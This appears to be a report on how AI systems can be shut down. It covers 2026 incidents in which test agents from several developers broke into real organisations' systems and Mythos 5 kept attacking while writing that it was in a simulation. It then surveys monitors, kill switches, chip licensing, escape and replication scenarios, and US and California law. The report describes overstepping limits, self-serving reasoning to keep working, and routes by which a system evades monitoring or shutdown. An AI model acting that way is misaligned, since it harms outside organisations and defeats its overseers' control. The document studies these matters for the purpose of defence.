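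The agents also showed little attachment to staying switched on. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs but would give the others useful information. One coordinator approved such an experiment on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer had plenty of computing budget left but believed the grader would fail it whatever it did. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

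As in the worked example about disabling a switch, an agent that expects nothing more from its task loses nothing by being shut down. By the same reasoning, an agent that still expects to gain something may have a reason to stay on. Another agent had prepared a similar experiment but deleted it because it still saw a chance of passing and thought the experiment might spoil that chance. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that agents willing to stop on a hopeless task would be as willing to stop on a promising one.

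On balance, the agents were misaligned and adopted instrumental goals that nobody had given them, but there is little evidence that they acquired a new final goal. Their generosity to one another is the behavior that is hardest to explain by a wish to pass the test. It may have come from their training in teamwork, or they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate the training, so its evidence can't show why the agents were generous.

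The report's findings have other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove confidential material from the report. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered some of the attackers. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

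### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. All four happened during exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so these models did not have to break out of the test environment.

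The models drew different conclusions about where they were, according to Anthropic's later assessment. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet it was using was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it discovered its mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode from several points, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance.

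An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. It might have done no harm if it had had a working way to stop itself.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this as an explanation, but it later said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked the systems. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue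 the task.

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in any of the four cases, and no coordination between agents. It nevertheless discovered the cases only later, by searching old records. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the January case. Staff came across that case in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

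Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case reported by the British government's AI Security Institute. Testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta said its models also hacked real systems in tests before release. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Four developers reported such cases in one summer, so carelessness at a single company no longer adequately explains them.

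### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitors now check agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. It pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In June the staff on call had considered whether the agents' behaviour was bad enough to justify stopping the run. Under the new rule they would have had to show that nothing was wrong, which they could not have done, because they had correctly traced the alert to real agents doing things they weren't supposed to do. If OpenAI had treated that alert as one of the most serious kind, the rule would have required a pause about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

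If everyone meets the two half-hour targets, the total is an hour at most. That would have been fast enough on 11 July, when the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from the first stolen secrets to running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

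The rule also depends on a monitor raising the alarm. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the old incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5, because its repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too. The new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. Too many alarms could also lead engineers to ignore them, if each one means pausing an expensive experiment. Harold Brown feared the same would happen with missile warnings.

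For now, people decide whether to pause an evaluation. OpenAI is building a system that would end one automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. This is the opposite default from a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which fires unless its operator intervenes.

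## Since summer 2026: The shutdown options that remain

The automatic stop that OpenAI is building would end a process, which is the narrowest way to switch off an AI system. If that isn't enough, people can try broader measures, up to ones that would take hospitals and banks offline along with the AI. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into levels by the part of the system they act on, from software down to the power supply. They point out that the organisation able to shut down an AI at a given level may be neither its developer nor its owner. A developer that wants to stop its own model might have to call a cloud company, which might have to call the owner of a building.

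### From one process to the power grid

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, and they count from the moment somebody decides to act.

| Option | Who holds the control | Speed | What else it stops | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a process | Whoever runs the machine | Seconds | The task in progress | Another copy is running |
| Revoke credentials | The services that issued them | Seconds to hours | Anyone who shares them | The agent has others that nobody knows about |
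| Close an account or service | The developer or cloud company | Minutes | The customer's other work, or every customer's | The model runs somewhere else |
| Block network addresses | The target of the attack, or network companies | Minutes for one address, far longer for every route | Other users of those addresses | One route stays open |
| Disable chips | The data centre's operator | Minutes at a known site | Other jobs on the same chips | Nobody knows which chips to disable |
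| Cut a data centre's power | The data centre's operator, or the electricity company | Minutes with the operator's help, otherwise hours or days | Everyone with computers in the building | Backup power takes over |
| Act on grids or the internet | Electricity and network companies, governments | Unknown | Hospitals, payments, water supply | Copies run abroad or have their own power |

Data centres commonly run software that restarts programs that stop unexpectedly, so responders may have to disable that software before ending a process. They also need to find every other copy of the AI system. In July, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of its experimental model.

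Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch works partly by revoking credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a customer can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials Salesforce knows about, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that agents in tests have already acquired passwords and accounts their operators didn't know existed. An operator could revoke those only by resetting every password in the organisation.

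A developer or cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes. If it can't tell which customer is responsible, it can suspend the service for everybody, but many businesses now use these models in their daily work. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt operations around the world. The company would also lose money and might lose customers to its competitors. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build.

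An organisation under attack can quickly block a network address without help, but an agent may return from a different one. Cutting a whole site off from the internet is more thorough, but if the site's operator won't cooperate, the authorities would have to reach many private companies, including the networks that carry the site's traffic and the exchanges where networks meet. Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed route would be a problem.

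At a known data centre, staff can disconnect the chips running the model and leave the others alone. Cutting power to the whole building can also shut down computers belonging to other companies, and many data centres house dozens of them. If the electricity company cuts the power from outside, the data centre may keep running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened after data centres lost their grid connection. Someone inside would therefore have to turn off the batteries and generators too. If that person refused, officials would need the legal power to compel them, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that American authorities could not lawfully cut the power fast enough today.

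*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists shutting down power across whole regions as the most extreme class of response. Gruetzemacher thinks this would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for cases where humanity would otherwise imminently lose control over its own future.

The narrower measures could all fail for ordinary reasons. Colgan and colleagues list a developer that won't or can't act, monitoring and credentials that the system has turned against its operators, and people who can't agree in time that they have lost control. They add that a capable system could cause these failures by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown. Planning for each failure separately, as engineers do with pumps and valves, would then underestimate the danger, because the failures would tend to happen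 together.

Shutting down an AI system also depends on someone noticing the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automatic monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that once people know about an incident, they identify its source, the least disruptive measure that will halt it, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check that it has worked. It would be sensible to collect the contact details before an incident occurs.

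### How much hardware a copy needs

A copy of a model can act only where it can run, and the largest models need a lot of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. To run at a useful speed, it normally has to fit entirely in the chips' own fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the model needs eight of them. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for the text the model is working on.

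Eight such chips fill one standard AI server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A runaway copy of this model could not run unnoticed on people's laptops and keep working as before. It would need a server that somebody is paying for and probably watching.

Storing a copy is far easier than running one. An ordinary 1,000-gigabyte disk can hold the file, which would take about two and a quarter hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit a second. A server that normally sends out text doesn't need to send out 1,000 gigabytes, so an operator can cap its outgoing traffic low enough that the theft would take weeks.

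Smaller and compressed models weaken the hardware limit. Developers can store each weight in half a byte, which usually reduces quality somewhat, or train a small model to imitate a large one.

| Parameters | Bytes for each | Size of the weights | Least hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | 15 chips of 141 GB |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 8 chips |
| 1 trillion | ½ | 500 GB | 4 chips |
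| 100 billion | ½ | 50 GB | 1 chip |
| 8 billion | ½ | 4 GB | A laptop |

A model that fits on a laptop is easy to hide but much less capable than a frontier model from the same time. How reassuring this is depends on how capable small models become. Colgan and colleagues note that running even a large model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

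In tests, some models have copied themselves to another machine and started the copy when researchers gave them the access and tools, though mostly on computers with weak defences.

### Four situations

If the only copies of a model run on the operator's own servers, the operator can end the process, revoke credentials and cut the power without asking anyone. OpenAI was in this position in July. The most important technical precaution here is to keep the shutdown controls out of the model's reach, because an agent that gains administrator control of the machines might be able to interfere with those controls. Some agents gained that level of control over one of OpenAI's services in July.

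A copy on rented machines is harder to stop because the developer cannot stop it alone. Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and nobody has a full list of its credentials.

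The owner of the building could still stop this agent fairly easily. It runs on hardware that investigators can identify, which is why Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a case like this. The difficulty is tracing the agent to the building and then persuading or compelling somebody there to act. Colgan and colleagues also say that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

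With copies in many countries, even very good responders would probably miss some. If there are 50 copies and responders have an independent 95% chance of finding and stopping each one, the probability of stopping all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A surviving copy could make more. If the number of copies doubles every day, responders have to remove half of the day's total just to keep the number steady. The hardware limit helps them, because each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs a server whose loss somebody may notice.

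Speed matters most just after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system still depends on a few identifiable machines and has not yet built up spare copies. After that, stopping the running copies may not be enough. In Gruetzemacher's example, a system splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when governments are reconnecting their networks. This is a remote possibility, because the system would first need access to all those devices and would run very slowly across them. But it shows why Gruetzemacher treats containing a system and eliminating it as separate jobs, since a system that has only been contained could restart when people restore the networks.

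In the last situation, the model's weights are public and nobody can recall them. Responders can still stop any particular agent built on the model. If an agent is running on eight rented chips, the thousands of copies of the weights held by strangers don't make it harder to switch off. But responders can't prevent someone from starting it again an hour later on another machine.

A government that managed to remove open-weight models from public use would also be taking them from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used one to help it respond to the attack in July. Control over chips is the only option on the list that might limit a public model everywhere, since the model can't run without them.

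### Chips that stop without permission

A keep-alive signal lets a chip run only while it keeps receiving permission, so the chip stops by itself if the signal ends. Most off switches instead send an order, which has to arrive and be obeyed. Mark Nitzberg described a strict version of the keep-alive signal to Hall, in which a message from the authorities must reach every data-centre chip each minute.

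*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, proposed an "operating license" for each chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The license's main purpose was to make smuggled chips useless, not to stop a rogue AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each license allows a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner obtains another license.

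Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A chip that needs fresh permission to keep running would still stop there once its current permission ran out.

In Petrie's design, a small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key, and the signed number is the licence. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when none is left, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls. Because every request contains a new number, an attacker can't reuse an old licence. Each chip would have thousands of these circuits, and even 10,000 would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia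 H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts that do the computing.

A power cut resets the allowance to zero. When power returns, even from a backup generator, the chip can't do anything until it receives a new licence, so a brief interruption could become a permanent shutdown if the authority withheld the licence. The rule would be a nuisance after an ordinary power cut, because thousands of innocent owners would need new licences at once.

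*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier outlined a weaker system that manufacturers might add to existing chips through an update within a year. A power cut destroys the rest of the current licence, but the chip can restart with an unused one from its memory. An owner who had saved up licences could therefore keep using the chip long after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

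The authority's secret key would be an obvious target. A thief could use it to produce unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes requiring several organisations to sign each licence and keeping backups of the keys in different places. An attacker could also cut the network, which would stop every chip once its allowance ran out.

The length of a licence therefore matters a great deal. Petrie's example from 2024 allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which at 1.7 billion cycles a second is just under a week. Engineers would have days to repair a broken connection, but a rogue model could also keep running for days. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, the model would stop almost immediately, but every other job on the chips would also stop whenever the network failed for more than a minute. Drone designers face the same dilemma when they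 decide what an aircraft should do after losing its radio link.

Licensed chips would probably work better against large projects than against a single escaped copy. Petrie's main security goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which addresses the threat of someone training a new frontier model in secret. But running an existing trillion-parameter model takes only eight chips, and a determined group with laboratory equipment might unlock that many.

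Many chips already contain some of the necessary parts. CNAS cites the iPhone, which uses similar features to block unauthorised apps. But commercial versions are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop versions that could. Axios was still describing the licence as a proposal in September 2026, and withholding a licence can't stop chips that were sold without a licence requirement.

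### An off switch for AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Soares and Fallenstein worked on corrigibility, uses "off switch" more broadly to mean the ability of governments to monitor and restrict AI development everywhere. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research compares this with an American national project aimed at global dominance, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. MIRI concludes that only the off switch, probably followed by a halt, avoids an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe.

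*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop dangerous advances towards AI that far surpasses people, while keeping today's useful applications available. The agreement relies on tracking chips because software is hard to monitor. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML supplies the machines TSMC uses to make them. States would have to gather large clusters of chips in monitored places, track new chips as they leave the factories and let others verify how the chips are used.

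*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes related measures, including kill switches on the chips and limits on the connections between them. Governments would also agree in advance on warning signs, such as a model that can replicate on its own, and on how they would respond.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against a plan that some governments might prefer, which is to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. The annotations say that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The draft is published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a halt.

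That advice will persuade only people who already accept most of the book's argument. Building the switch first is easier to defend, because it would be useful under a wide range of views about how dangerous AI is. MIRI's plan does have a large advantage over every measure that responds to an escape, because it acts while the chips are still in known buildings and before anyone has trained the system people fear.

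The plan's weaknesses are mostly political. The United States and China would both have to join, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons give little reason to expect that soon. The chip features that inspectors would need most are among the least developed. The plan is also much better at preventing new models than at stopping existing ones, since a single server running a trillion-parameter model might be too small to count as a large cluster.

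### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three actions the United States could take alone and at short notice if prevention failed and a hostile AI spread around the world. He assumed the AI was so dangerous that people would accept enormous damage to stop it.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. It would exceed three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

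Even then, the chips might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are well shielded by their ordinary construction. The power grid would be more exposed, and people need it at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the idea is probably not viable, and if the targets are a few known data centres, cutting their power would be better.

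Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it. One is to disrupt the system that networks use to share routes for sending data. The companies at the core of the internet, most of which are probably outside the United States, would have to withdraw their routes almost simultaneously.

Another option is to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier, because 12 organisations run its 13 main servers and nine of the 12 are American. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. The directory exists mainly because people find numbers hard to remember, and an AI could store the numerical addresses instead of looking them up.

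The remaining method is physical disconnection. More than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables join the world's networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, smaller exchanges and private cables would still carry some. All three methods would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the internet.

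Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. He describes programs called "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete copies of the rogue system. In his 2019 debate with Russell, LeCun had expected a machine of this kind to win.

Vermeer is less confident. A tightly restricted hunter may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but a hunter without restrictions could become a second rogue AI. He does see one advantage, since the hunter could use whole data centres while its target would have to steal computing power. Vermeer was writing in 2025, before the Berkeley experiments of 2026, in which models sometimes protected other AIs from shutdown. That behaviour would be a serious defect in a hunter.

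He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, though AI tools look somewhat more promising than the other two. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate their responses before a crisis, and he thinks prevention is essential because good countermeasures are lacking.

These conclusions apply to a narrow and extreme case. Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres because they lack global reach, so his study doesn't show that they would fail. In his interview with Hall, he said local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. A global cutoff is much harder than the local one he called trivial, largely because people in different countries would have to carry out a great many local cutoffs at nearly the same time. Governments can't make that easy, but they could agree beforehand on who calls whom and which machines to shut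 down first.

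## 2024 to 2026: Who may order an AI system shut down

Agreeing beforehand on who calls whom helps only if the caller has the authority to order a shutdown. In 2024 that authority lay mostly with the companies. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The promise was voluntary and each company set its own thresholds, though some news reports called it a kill switch.

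California's legislature tried to make a similar duty binding that summer. Its bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy and modified version under its control, but not copies controlled by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes, he called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to strict standards for even a system's most basic functions.

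The European Union's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, requires a way to stop "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run electricity networks. The person overseeing one must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under the original timetable, this clause would have applied to most such systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's drones.

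### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government came closest to switching off a frontier model in June 2026, through export law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against such work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

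At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main demand. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

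The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported at 12:25 a.m. that they were already offline, so the withdrawal took about seven hours at most. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the withdrawal affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models kept running.

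The government did not officially explain the order. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick what analysis the order was based on and whether other companies should expect the same. Unofficially, both sides agreed that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

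*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

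Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the only working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result. But the government has published no evidence for the more serious account, so Anthropic's account is better supported.

The government lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

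The episode shows that a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours when a government orders it to. It provides much less evidence about shutting down a machine that resists, because neither model was trying to stay available and Anthropic's staff controlled the servers throughout. The order also concerned only who could use the models. Anthropic could have kept running both for its American staff, so a misaligned agent inside the company's own network could have kept working without breaching the order.

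### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Such letters take effect without public rule-making, and the department doesn't publish them. Just Security considered the breadth of this one unprecedented.

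According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence and a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology. The regulation was an odd choice because it concerns users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count. But a customer who types a question receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

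The government could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on enough of those answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this argument would succeed. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

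Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted. Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which it would probably not have needed to do if the law already covered remote access.

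No court ruled on whether the commerce secretary had this authority. Legion, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's own lawyers. A future commerce secretary could therefore try the same thing, with the authority still uncertain.

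### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an explicit shutdown power. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) complains that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. These are the main provisions of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026):

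| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices |
| Which companies? | Those that run such a system or a product built on one, offer it to others as an online service, and took at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
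| Who gives the order? | The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| What must the company do next? | Keep the weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied |
| How can it appeal? | Ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or petition a federal appeals court within 60 days |
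| What are the fines? | Up to $2 million a day for most violations, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The secretary may give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
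- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the item about deaths and damage requires harm, so the government could act on a warning sign such as shutdown resistance. That is sensible if the system might become harder to stop later. But the bill defines loss of control very loosely, as the pursuit of any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control. Taken literally, the bill's definition would also cover a chatbot that flatters its users when its developer wanted candour. An order must be "proportionate", which should rule out shutting down such a chatbot, but the secretary would decide what is proportionate.

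The bill is a poor fit for the events that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The Department of Homeland Security might argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. Even then, the bill would not cover the experimental model behind most of the attack, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering that model, because its shutdown duty applied before training began.

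The June case would probably not have qualified either. A person had tricked Fable 5 into finding software flaws, which is misuse, and nobody reported deaths or large losses.

The revenue test creates another gap. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, the bill would not cover Fable 5's operator until at least January 2027, missing the months when people know least about how the model behaves. The department could close this gap by counting successive versions as one technology when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

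Reports would also arrive slowly, since a company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the government. In July, OpenAI's agents lost their access at Hugging Face about two days after they first stole secrets there. The emergency power would be of little use in a case like that unless the company told the government long before the deadline.

The bill doesn't mention the armed forces, exempt military uses or give the Pentagon any duties. The Pentagon would not be a covered company, because it doesn't earn $500 million by selling access to a model, but a company that supplies it could be. However, Anthropic told a court that it could not disable Claude once the model was running on the government's own systems. If so, the secretary could order the company to shut down a military copy that only the military could reach. The bill from Senators Coons and Reed would deal with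 that copy more directly by making the Pentagon responsible for its own off switches.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California tries again

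Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom revived parts of it in an executive order of 18 September 2026, following the summer's incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order told the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up its work on recent AI oversight laws, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, but did not yet require one. The governor's office announced the experts five days later.

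Congress may limit what California can do next. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing frontier AI, would have stopped states from adding new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That list includes the audits Newsom wants but not a kill switch. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revision that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Lieu also wants states to be free to go beyond federal rules, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a bill that stopped them.

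The practical argument for a single national authority is that a company normally serves every state from the same servers, so a shutdown order from California could affect customers nationwide. Two governments might also give conflicting orders in the same emergency. The argument for state authority is that California is home to many of the leading developers and can act when Congress doesn't.

### Wrongful or political use

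*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The June order gave critics a real example. The Trump administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. According to Rozenshtein, the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has vulnerabilities and asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use every time somebody finds one.

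None of this proves that the motive was political. Amazon's report was real, and the government was also restricting one of Anthropic's competitors, though less formally. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Some Europeans feared that Washington had shown it could cut them off from American AI at will. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, replies in the commentary *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been sensible or misguided, but was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe.

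Most people who fear abuse want a better law rather than no law. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that outside experts should assess the risk first and that the law should guard against political favouritism.

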